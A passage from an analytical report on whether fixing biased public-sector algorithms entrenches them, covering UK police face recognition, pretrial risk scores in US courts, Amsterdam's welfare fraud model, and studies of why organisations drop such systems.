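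The arrests are better evidence than the crime figures. Police can link an arrest to a camera alert about a particular person, although an arrest isn't a conviction. A fall in crime from one year to the next has many possible causes, and the government gives no figures for similar areas without cameras. If crime also fell by a tenth in neighbouring town centres, there would be no visible effect from the cameras. Extra officers in Croydon during the pilot might also have deterred crime, even without cameras.

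The government also cites the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where face recognition led police to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrest seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were correctly matched but not arrested. A supporter of the technology would count those stops as useful supervision, while an abolitionist would count them as harm.

A trial on London's railways had much weaker results. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. How much a camera helps depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past, so the rail trial doesn't contradict the Croydon results. But it does show that a system with very few false matches can still be useless in a particular place. As the headline indicates, London expanded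 live face recognition despite the trial's results.

### Did the repair entrench the system?

Police kept using the national system after bias was found, and searched more as the evidence against it accumulated. Wilding and Milmo found that searches had risen by 330% in a year, well before the government announced a new algorithm. In 2025 the inspectorate that later criticised the searches urged forces to "fully exploit" them and wanted officers to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This counts against the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, in which the repair saves a system that its errors would otherwise have ended, because the people in charge of this one showed no sign of giving it up.

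Officials used the repair to reassure people, as the legitimation argument predicts. The 2026 statement mentioned the algorithm "without bias" alongside the money for more vans, although the new algorithm searches stored photographs and the vans use different software. In the same statement, the former counter-terrorism police chief Neil Basu called the consultation "absolutely necessary to ensure this new technology was acceptable to the wider public". But the reassurance may fail. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published alongside the bias results, describes a government survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The respondents answered before they could have read about the bias or the replacement. Repeating the survey and telling only half the respondents about the new algorithm would show whether the news makes people more comfortable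 with live cameras too.

Campaigners may have lost their best argument almost as soon as they got it, because the public learned about the scale of the bias and the purchase of a replacement on the same day. That was more than a year after police chiefs were warned. Earlier publication would have let opponents press for a pause before police had a repair to point to. Big Brother Watch also objects to treating everyone on a high street as a suspect, so its opposition does not depend on the accuracy argument.

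There is little evidence here so far that repairing a system requires collecting more photographs of faces. The police database was already growing before the repair, as forces added custody photographs, and Idemia's software doesn't obviously require British police to collect any more. Giving police access to passport and driving-licence photographs would be a much larger change. A more accurate algorithm could make that access practical, but the government has only asked about it so far.

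Dependence has the best evidence, but it came about in the reverse of the order critics usually describe. Forces already relied on the leads, so police chiefs gave up the first repair, a higher threshold that produced fewer of them, and waited for an algorithm that would not. Their motives may not have been cynical. Software that finds more of the right people and fewer of the wrong ones is better for both victims and suspects, whereas a higher threshold makes police miss some offenders. But that doesn't explain why they had to keep the lower threshold while they waited. Police are likely to accept repairs that preserve leads much more readily than repairs that reduce them.

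We have less evidence that work on bias diverted effort from stronger demands. Civil liberties groups spent time answering a consultation, but Big Brother Watch was still calling for a halt and obtaining new figures from police. Risk compensation is also hard to judge before forces have the new algorithm. If it occurs, officers who have heard that the software is unbiased will check its matches less carefully or submit worse pictures. The inspectors found both problems when officers were using the old software, so their counts could serve as a baseline.

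None of this shows what would have happened without the repair, but one police force provides a partial comparison. Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Evidence of bias can therefore stop a deployment, at least temporarily and when a single force makes the decision. If Essex resumes because the risks have been dealt with, the repair will have helped bring back a system that had stopped. That would be better evidence of entrenchment than anything in the national case, although a supporter could fairly answer that the pause had worked as intended.

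The wider use of live face recognition offers a weaker comparison. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023 and recommended a threshold of 0.64, which the Home Office adopted, though police can choose a lower one, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Of the 613 live deployments between 2015 and September 2025, 76% took place in 2024 and 2025, according to Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026. This sharp increase followed a test that gave police a recommended setting, which fits the entrenchment argument. But searches of stored photographs also increased sharply without any such reassurance, so something else, such as political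 support or falling costs, may explain both.

If forces adopt the new algorithm at different times, starting in 2027, a better test could be possible. Researchers could compare searches per recorded crime in forces that have switched with those in forces still waiting, and count wrongful stops and arrests in both. If repairs entrench the system by encouraging use, searches should rise faster after a force switches. Enthusiastic forces will probably switch first, which would exaggerate the effect, so the Home Office would do better to set the order by lottery.

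## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices

Researchers have tested pretrial risk scores in two places by randomly choosing which court cases came with a score. Illinois has ended cash bail, the practice the scores were supposed to reform. Amsterdam built a welfare fraud score, corrected its bias, tested it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

### A substitute for cash bail

Under cash bail, a judge sets a sum that the accused person must pay to go home, so release depends on money rather than on how dangerous the person is. Reformers wanted courts to base release on risk instead, and a score seemed to offer a way to measure it. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris and Rand Paul introduced a bill to replace money bail with risk assessments. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) reports that a quarter of Americans then lived somewhere that used a pretrial score, up from a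 tenth four years earlier.

Supporters expected risk scores to replace biased judgement with objective measurement and so keep more people out of jail. Green rejects both expectations. A score moves discretion to other people without removing it. Someone still has to define risk, record the facts about each person, set the cut-off for "high" risk, and decide whether to follow the score. The cut-offs vary widely, and in some tools the highest category has a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%.

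Green argues that a risk score makes a political choice look like a scientific finding, which is the legitimation argument applied to jail. Green cites research in which probation officers and others said that scores gave them defensible grounds for their decisions and made them less open to criticism. These comments explain why officials like scores, but they don't show that anyone else has become more comfortable with detention.

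New Jersey is Green's best example of how easily officials can adjust a score. The state almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 and gave judges the PSA. After police rearrested several people whom courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the tool. The revised PSA recommended detention for everyone facing those charges, regardless of their predicted risk, and the state later extended the rule to more offences.

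New Jersey's jails held far fewer people awaiting trial after the reform, but the state ended most cash bail at the same time, so the drop isn't good evidence for the risk score. An attorney general could have demanded detention for gun charges without a score, so the gun rule isn't good evidence against using one. But the rule does show that reformers who negotiate lenient cut-offs can't count on keeping them.

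Green also draws on a mathematical limit to how fair a score can be. Suppose that police later rearrest 40 of every 100 people in one group and 20 of every 100 in another. In each group, a score flags 60% of the people whom police will rearrest, and 60% of its flags are right. In the first group it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is 27% of the 60 people whom police won't rearrest. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 whom police won't rearrest. A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, yet the false positive rate is nearly three times as high in the first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, explain that no score can equalise all three measures except in highly unusual circumstances, such as when the groups have the same underlying rate.

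Green takes this as proof that treating everyone by the same rule can't produce real equality when their circumstances are unequal. The arithmetic shows only that adjusting the score can't remove every disparity while arrest rates differ, so a complaint about those disparities is partly a complaint about policing and poverty. It doesn't show whether to give up on scores, because a judge without a score faces the same unequal arrest rates.

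### The advocates who changed sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute had encouraged courts to adopt risk scores, but it reversed its position in *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). It said the tools learn from data shaped by racism in policing and the courts, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". It was also disappointed with the results. Some places that adopted reforms released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The Institute also admitted that it had planned its programme without the people most affected, and had been too busy fighting cash bail to listen to civil rights groups that objected.

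The Institute had always opposed using scores to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set curfews, electronic monitoring and other conditions. But it did not call for an end to pretrial detention. It supported detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, along with practical help such as transport to court. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (November 2020), the Institute added that scores can't accurately predict who will flee or commit a violent crime, and that they label as "risky" people who are likely to succeed.

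Other reformers disagreed. In the same month as the Institute's reversal, NAPSA (2020), the association of agencies that supervise people awaiting trial, recommended risk scores and called for a ban on money bail. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) defended the tools against the concerns that had led organisations to turn against them.

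The evidence on accuracy partly supports both sides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier review of six pretrial tools, conducted by Desmarais and co-authors. When the tools compared a person who later missed court or was arrested with one who didn't, they rated the first person as higher risk 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the 11 studies that compared racial groups found similar accuracy, while three found the scores less accurate for defendants of colour. So "not able to predict" is too strong, but a tool that gets about a third of these comparisons wrong is a weak basis for jailing anyone.

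### What judges did with the scores

The accuracy of a risk score matters only if the score changes decisions. Kentucky made its judges consult one in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with a larger effect for people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A comparison over time can't separate the score's effect from other changes in those years, but the sudden rise and slow decline suggest that judges followed the new rule at first and gradually stopped.

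Randomised trials avoid that problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff printed the PSA for the court only in even-numbered cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 early cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and found little overall effect on decisions or on what people did afterwards. They saw hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but found no substantial effect on racial differences.

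The final report found that the score moved decisions toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, court officials asked for only a signature in 45% of cases when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the PSA, also helped fund this research, which makes the disappointing result more believable.

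A second trial in four Utah counties went differently. There the judge made the first decision from paper files alone, without hearing from either side. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 cases in which chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA. The two trials look like this side by side, with Dane County's decisions taken from the early cases and its arrests from the final report:

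| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Which was stricter, on the whole? | The score | The judges |
| Cases with no cash bail, without the score | 75% | 18% |
| Cases with no cash bail, with the score | 74% | 24% |
| New arrests, without the score | 27% before the case ended | About 16% within two years |
| New arrests, with the score | 28% before the case ended | About 17% within two years |

In Utah, seeing the score led judges to drop cash bail in about five more cases out of every hundred. The difference in arrests is small enough to be due to chance. Courts seem to move towards a score's recommendations, so its effect on release depends on how strict the judges already were and where local officials set the cut-offs. That would explain why the Pretrial Justice Institute saw good results in some places and none in others. It also fits Green's claim that scores do not guarantee less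 incarceration, although it counts against the expectation that they always increase it.

However, the recommendations influence officials only weakly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that Dane County officials who had not seen the recommendation decided against it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and that seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Following the score every time would have led to significantly more mistakes than the officials made on missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

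Better software might improve bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and others trained a machine-learning model on real bail cases. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. This is probably the best argument for repairing the scores. But the crime measured was mainly failure to appear in court, and the simulated gains depend on judges following advice that they often override in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

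When judges ignore risk scores, fixing a score can do less good, but it is also harder to argue against building one on the grounds that it causes detention. Even a score that doesn't affect who goes to jail could still legitimise detention if its presence reassures the public.

### Predicting an arrest and preventing one

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the Dane County trial changed so little. The PSA may not have ranked people well there, since those with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than those with low scores. Alternatively, bail itself may have little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay a small sum, so the court's decision would not change how the other 95% behave.

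If that estimate is roughly right, even a perfect risk score wouldn't help much. Suppose that 28 of every 100 people would commit a new offence if the court released them without bail, and that bail would stop 5 of them. A judge who used a perfect score to set bail for all 28 would prevent 5 offences and impose 23 useless bail orders. Some of those 23 people would stay in jail because they couldn't pay.

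Imai and colleagues propose a fix for this problem. Their "triage score" uses two predictions about each person, one for release and one for cash bail. That gives four types of people: those who will stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, those who will offend either way, and those who will offend only if bail is set, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. An ordinary risk score can't distinguish the second type from the third, since both offend if released. The triage score also lets officials specify how bad they consider needless detention. The researchers have worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but have not built a tool that courts could use.

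A triage score would close the gap between prediction and decision that Wang and colleagues count among the flaws of predictive optimization. But it might recommend so little bail that a county would do as well to abolish bail. The researchers call the 5% estimate part of their best current guess. Even so, it is a stronger argument against cash bail than against the score, because it suggests that people are paying for their freedom, or losing it, with almost no benefit to anyone.

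### Illinois without cash bail

Illinois abolished cash bail on 18 September 2023. The Pretrial Fairness Act also restricted detention and limited later changes to the conditions of release (Olson and Stemen, 2025, *Evaluating the Implementation and Impact of Illinois' Pretrial Fairness Act*). It limited the use of risk scores rather than abolishing them. Courts may consult a validated score when they set conditions of release, and defence lawyers can challenge it, but a court can't refuse release based on a score alone.

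The early results did not match predictions of disaster. Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, which is evaluating the law, found that jail bookings and jail populations fell more in the first three months than past trends would suggest. *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) reports that after a year, jail populations were down and the rate of missed court dates had not changed. The Daily Herald's *What's happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* reports a decline in missed dates, with important caveats, so the safest conclusion is that there was no visible increase. Crime also fell, but that is weak evidence because people awaiting trial commit only part of it.

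A better measure is how many released people commit new offences. Figures are available from an earlier reform in Cook County, which contains Chicago. In 2017, the county told its judges to set only bail that people could afford. The Circuit Court of Cook County reported that about 17% of released defendants were accused of new crimes both before and after the order, while missed court dates among people charged with felonies rose from 17% to 20%. But the order mainly changed whether people had to pay for release and did not dramatically change how many were released, so these figures are weak evidence about releasing people who would otherwise have stayed in jail.

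The fall in jail numbers has not lasted everywhere. The Chicago Reporter found that the average population of Cook County's jail dropped by just over 14% after the 2023 law but has since risen above its old level. WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026) shows that detention rates can differ quite a lot between courts working under the same law. Even when a jail holds as many people as before, the reasons may be different, since judges now have to order detention openly and can't achieve it by setting bail they expect nobody to pay. This is more honest, but an abolitionist would be right not to count it as a reduction in the number of people jailed.

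Kentucky came closer to removing the decision itself by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. The reduction in detention is large compared with any that the randomised trials found from giving judges advice. But the programme covered only low-level offences, and whether less detention is worth more missed appearances is a value judgement.

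New Jersey and Illinois both ended most or all cash bail, but only New Jersey centred its reform on a risk score. Both states at first had fewer people in jail, which suggests that a state can reduce detention without centring its reform on a score. The comparison can't show much more than that, because scores remain available in Illinois, the laws differ in other ways, and crime and policing changed between 2017 and 2023. An Illinois county could find out what a score adds by copying Dane County's method and showing the score to the court in every second case.

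### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud score

In 2021, Amsterdam began building a welfare fraud detector that was meant to avoid the discrimination found in earlier ones. The system, Smart Check, screened new benefit applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, which an official then examined. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained the model on historical data and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from each piece of information so that officials can see what raised an applicant's score.

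In tests, the model unfairly picked out migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. In a standard version of the method, each case gets the weight

(share of people in the group × share of all cases investigated) / share of cases that are both

For example, say half of past applicants were migrants, and officials investigated 50% of the migrants and 30% of everyone else, or 40% overall. An investigated migrant's case gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.8, and an investigated non-migrant's gets (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.15, or about 1.33. The same formula adjusts the weights of cases that officials didn't investigate. In the weighted data both groups have an investigation rate of 40%, so the model is less likely to link being a migrant, or traits correlated with it, to a higher risk.

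This removes an association from old records, but it can't guarantee how the model will treat new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. It also doesn't help groups the designers didn't adjust for. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that when the city ran Smart Check on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women. The earlier bias had been against men, so a new bias in the opposite direction seems to have followed the correction. A pilot is small, so some of the shift could be chance, but an unstable bias is itself a problem for a city that has promised to treat people equally.

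The pilot tested whether Smart Check was fair and whether it was good at finding the right applications. It was neither, according to MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists could examine the system because the city had released several versions of the model and data on how it assessed real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center, which also published the investigation. Officials had said in advance that they would use the pilot to decide whether this way of working was better for residents, and Amsterdam dropped the system.

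The city had also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people who receive benefits. Officials wanted to know whether they could search for fraud accurately and without discrimination. The council opposed the project because it objected to the city treating people who ask for help as suspects. Better training data could address the officials' concern but not the council's objection, so more consultation of the same kind was unlikely to lead to agreement.

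### Refusing a purpose or dropping a bad tool

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, as the council wanted, but it did so because the pilot failed. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the tool, and council members would still have objected. The city also continued to investigate welfare applicants by hand. The failure is therefore evidence against this tool, and perhaps against the hope that a careful public body can always correct a biased model, but it isn't evidence that looking for fraud is wrong.

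The Dane County result also concerns whether a tool works. The score changed no outcomes, so it isn't worth much money or trouble, but it also did no measurable harm, which counts against critics who expected it to send more people to jail. Utah is the better case for repair, at least for people who want less cash bail and have to work with strict judges. Even there, judges with the score still imposed cash bail or detention in about three-quarters of cases, so a campaigner who could get the law changed would have little reason to settle for the score.

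None of the trials could show that jailing people for what they might do is wrong, because their measures of success included how many arrests a court prevents. Green's argument and the Participation Council's therefore have to rest on moral grounds. Illinois and Kentucky provide practical evidence against the reply that courts need a risk score before they can stop requiring money bail. That reply is often what makes refusal look irresponsible.

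The two pilots also had different effects on the people who ran them. Dane County's trial ended in December 2019, and the county began providing the score in all eligible cases the next month, as *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced. The final results came four years later and showed no benefit, but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool the county's courts use. Amsterdam had made its pilot a condition of going further, and its case is a counterexample to the idea that repairing a system always entrenches it.

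## What makes organisations drop a system

The entrenchment argument depends on whether organisations more often keep a flawed system or drop it, and the pilots in Dane County and Amsterdam can't show which is more common. If organisations that learn of bias usually repair the system and keep using it, people who want it gone have good reason to distrust repairs. The argument is weaker if organisations often withdraw the system, because exposing bias is then a way of getting rid of it.

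Three studies have collected systems that organisations dropped, or that campaigners wanted them to drop. These studies are better evidence about why organisations drop systems than about how often they do. The ideal study would list every system shown to be biased and follow each one for several years, but nobody seems to have done this.

### What the studies counted

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. The researchers asked experts for examples, searched news and official documents, then examined 12 cases in depth, interviewing 23 people. Public bodies had stopped 31 of the systems after putting them to use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans and moratoriums,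 many of them on face recognition, which some of the police forces concerned may already have tried.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) used news reports, court papers, public records and social media posts to study 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them an organisation had dropped the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use. The researchers chose campaigns partly for how much public information existed, so 60% is not a success rate for such campaigns. They also counted a product as dropped if any one customer dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, is among the 24 because Los Angeles gave it up in 2020, though its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities.

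Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the organisations' responses recorded in a public database of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and 143 of the 2,109 entries matched. They removed 52 that didn't involve AI or in which the organisation hadn't abandoned the system, which left 91 cases. In 85% of these, the organisation had deployed the system before abandoning it. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondent thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't.

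### Bias is seldom the only reason

The database and the survey suggest almost opposite reasons for giving up on a system. A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases:

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, campaigners or the public | 45 | 8 |
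| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Too little money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Chappidi and Singh give somewhat different database counts for four of these rows elsewhere in the paper, but the pattern is the same. It mostly reflects where they looked. The database exists to record harm, so nearly all its cases involve harm. The survey reached people through professional networks, and many of their projects ended before the public could have heard of them. The survey has only 17 cases, five of which went ahead, so it can't establish how common any reason is. It does show that an organisation may drop a system for reasons that have nothing to do with outside critics.

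Redden and colleagues found that officials' concerns about whether a public system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions to drop one, while their concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19. These figures favour the strategy of Wang and colleagues, who argued that predictive tools fail by their makers' own standards. An official who disagrees with a campaigner about policing may still not want to pay for a tool that doesn't work.

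One example is a tool for predicting gun and knife crime in the English West Midlands. Its developers had claimed that it was up to 75% accurate, but when West Midlands Police tested it, they found it was between 14% and 19% accurate in their area. The developers then fixed a coding flaw, which roughly doubled the accuracy, to between 25% and 38% at best. In August 2020 the force's ethics committee, a group of volunteer experts, still rejected a proposal to continue.

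The reasons organisations give for dropping a system may not be the real ones. When Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, their chief blamed the cost of the pandemic, while a coordinator of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the group's organising. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it when announcing its withdrawal. Admitting to bias may invite a lawsuit, so counts of stated reasons probably understate how much bias mattered. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, since they want credit for a victory. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they often couldn't tell how much media coverage had influenced a decision.

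### What happens after exposure

Johnson and colleagues divide a typical campaign against an algorithm into six phases, which can repeat or overlap: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Critics learn that it exists or does harm, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner. The owner, a court or a legislature then decides whether to repair the algorithm, drop it or leave it alone. If someone decides to drop it, the last phase is winding it down and dealing with its past decisions.

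Many owners tried to repair their algorithm before they dropped it. A repair may delay a system's removal, but the study doesn't measure by how much. Other repaired systems survived. Jordan's Takaful programme, for example, uses an algorithm to decide which poor families receive cash. After people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing, officials stopped using it to set amounts and used it only to judge eligibility. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the algorithm was wrongly turning away people in need, but the programme was still running when the researchers finished their study.

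The speed of withdrawal varied widely. In May 2023 a user posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity, gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories. The charity announced two days later that it would shut Tessa down. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, but residents learned of it only when researchers published a paper in October 2018, and the city didn't confirm that the pilot had ended until June 2020.

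Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped consumer products faster than systems used on other people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. Standalone products were also easier to drop than algorithms built into an official process, because removing such an algorithm means finding another way to make the decision. Police face recognition and pretrial risk scores are in the slower group in both comparisons. This fits the British evidence that police depended on leads from face recognition, and it suggests that a chatbot company's reaction to embarrassment is a poor guide to what a police force will do.

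Even severe and well-documented harm may not stop an official system quickly. Australia's "robodebt" system estimated people's incomes by averaging and sent debt notices to those it calculated had been overpaid benefits. At one point it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the government had previously sent in a year. People had to prove they didn't owe the money. The system ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and protests, until a court challenge succeeded in November 2019. The government later agreed to repay A$721 million.

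Courts can force an owner to withdraw a system, but the litigation takes a lot of time and money. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours challenging an algorithm that had cut home-care budgets, and more than $40,000 on experts. Johnson and colleagues found that banning a type of system with a new law takes far less time and money than persuading a court to apply an existing law. Campaigners who can win a ban may therefore do better to seek one than to expose biased systems one at a time.

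### Systems that came back

An organisation may cancel one system and adopt another that does the same job. Spokane, in Washington State, spent nearly three years on SAFER, a pretrial risk score it had commissioned from a local university. Because of staff turnover and software glitches, SAFER never worked as intended, so officials scrapped it and adopted the PSA. Spokane counts as a cancellation in the list of 61, but defendants there still received a risk score.

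In February 2020, Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using Clearview AI, a face recognition service that searches billions of photographs taken from the internet. The force had also bought face recognition from NEC. Los Angeles County ended a pilot that scored children's risk of serious harm after finding that 95% of its warnings were false positives, but the report explaining the decision recommended that the county keep exploring predictive analytics. The UK's Home Office abandoned a tool for sorting visa applications shortly before a court was due to review it, and said it would redesign the process.

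Chappidi and Singh found that so many abandoned systems came back that they call resurrection a likely outcome. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but went on testing them in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to run it. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects given more time or staff.

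A product can also continue under a different company name. PredPol became Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system for police, bought its intellectual property and kept versions of the predictive software going.

Whether a system returns probably depends on why the agency dropped it. If the tool was too expensive or unreliable, a cheaper or more accurate one removes the objection, but a law that bans the tool's purpose also covers its successor. Police in Santa Cruz, California, for example, stopped using predictive policing in 2017 and could have resumed at any time until the city council banned it in 2020. None of the studies compares how often systems return after bans and after other withdrawals, but this would be feasible because public records list many of the contracts.

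### Loud failures and quiet repairs

Newspapers and incident databases are more likely to report an organisation withdrawing a system than a vendor updating one. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations learn that their systems are biased, 900 repair them and 100 drop them. The public hears about 80 of the withdrawals but only 45 of the repairs. Withdrawals then make up 64% of the public cases, although only 10% of the organisations dropped their systems.

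The studies' methods add to this problem. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that had ended, so their list can't include any that survived. It includes ten legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still undecided and one ended early because the government gave way. Lawsuits that failed to stop a system would not be on the list, so this record can't show how often legal challenges succeed. Chappidi and Singh removed cases in which the owner had merely updated the system or brought it back. That was sensible for a study of abandonment, but those were some of the most useful cases for studying entrenchment, and they don't report how many there were.

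The 91 abandoned systems equal about 4% of the 2,109 database entries, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many exposed systems end. Some entries describe scams or problems with datasets, where there was no AI system to withdraw, and others may leave out what the owner did later.

Some withdrawals are quiet too, as the survey shows, but most of those projects ended before anyone outside had exposed a harm, so they are weak evidence about how organisations respond to exposure. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that exposing bias leads only to repair, but not good enough to establish whether repair follows exposure twice as often as withdrawal or twenty times as often.

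Following up published audits would give better evidence of how often organisations drop a system. *Gender Shades* makes this possible on a very small scale, because it named the three companies it audited before anyone knew how they would respond. All three repaired their systems, and two later stepped back from selling face recognition to police. Following up a few hundred audits could show how many systems their owners left alone, repaired, dropped or revived.

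### What arguments do to managers

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researcher decides who hears which argument. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz recruited about 500 American adults with management experience for *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) and asked each to consider two business cases. In one, a technology company could adopt an algorithm to screen job applicants, and 71% of the candidates the algorithm recommended were men. In the other, a bank could adopt a small business lending algorithm that set interest rates about 0.03 percentage points higher for Black and Latino borrowers than for white borrowers.

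The researchers based both cases on research in which the existing process was even more unequal than the algorithm. They showed the comparison figures to a third of the managers, let another third see them by making an extra click, and didn't mention them to the rest.

Before the second case, the managers read one of two opinion essays, or neither. The fatalistic essay, from *Fortune*, argued that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, so organisations should avoid it. The comparative essay, from *Harvard Business Review*, argued that a biased algorithm can still be worth using if people are more biased. The managers then rated how strongly they would recommend adopting the algorithm, and how likely it was to bring lawsuits or bad publicity. They answered again while imagining that engineers had spent six months working on the imbalance.

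The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the managers' answers varied. A fall of 0.28 would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile.

| What the manager read or imagined | Change in recommendation to adopt |
|---|---|
| The fatalistic essay | −0.28 |
| The comparative essay | +0.19 |
| Six months of engineering work | +0.27 |
| Figures showing that the existing process was more unequal | +0.65 |

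The fatalistic essay lowered managers' enthusiasm about as much as six months of repair work raised it. The essay had almost exactly the same effect after the imagined repair, and it had this effect even though the algorithms would have reduced inequality. When managers had to answer yes or no, the estimated fall was 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence that the essay made them reject the algorithm outright is weaker. The comparative essay's effect of 0.19 is also only borderline, although that essay did produce a clearer rise in yes answers.

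Managers who read the fatalistic essay rated lawsuits and bad publicity as 0.19 standard deviations more likely, though this result was also borderline. Some analyses also suggest they were less interested in seeing how the existing process performed. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that returns to them may reduce its risk of being sued without treating anyone more fairly.

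When managers were told that engineers had spent six months on a hypothetical repair, their support for the algorithm rose and their expected risk of lawsuits fell by 0.61 standard deviations, even though they weren't told what the engineers had achieved. This suggests that a company can win support by announcing a repair before showing that it works. It doesn't prove that anybody was fooled, because it is reasonable to think that six months of work would accomplish something.

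A second experiment tested a common complaint about AI's supporters, that they hide behind a "scientific veneer". About 500 managers read an expert's report for or against an algorithm. Some read a plain version by a sociologist, and others read a version by a physicist that repeated the same points in equations. The equations made the critical report more persuasive on the yes-or-no question, by 0.21 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on the favourable report. Neither result appeared on the graded scale. At least in this setting, technical trappings didn't mainly help AI's supporters, contrary to what Green's criticism of risk scores might suggest.

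The managers made hypothetical decisions, with nothing at stake, minutes after reading an essay. The two essays also differed in more than their main argument, including their authors and style. And the managers were deciding whether to adopt a new system; it may be much harder to persuade an organisation to drop one it already depends on.

### Compared with what?

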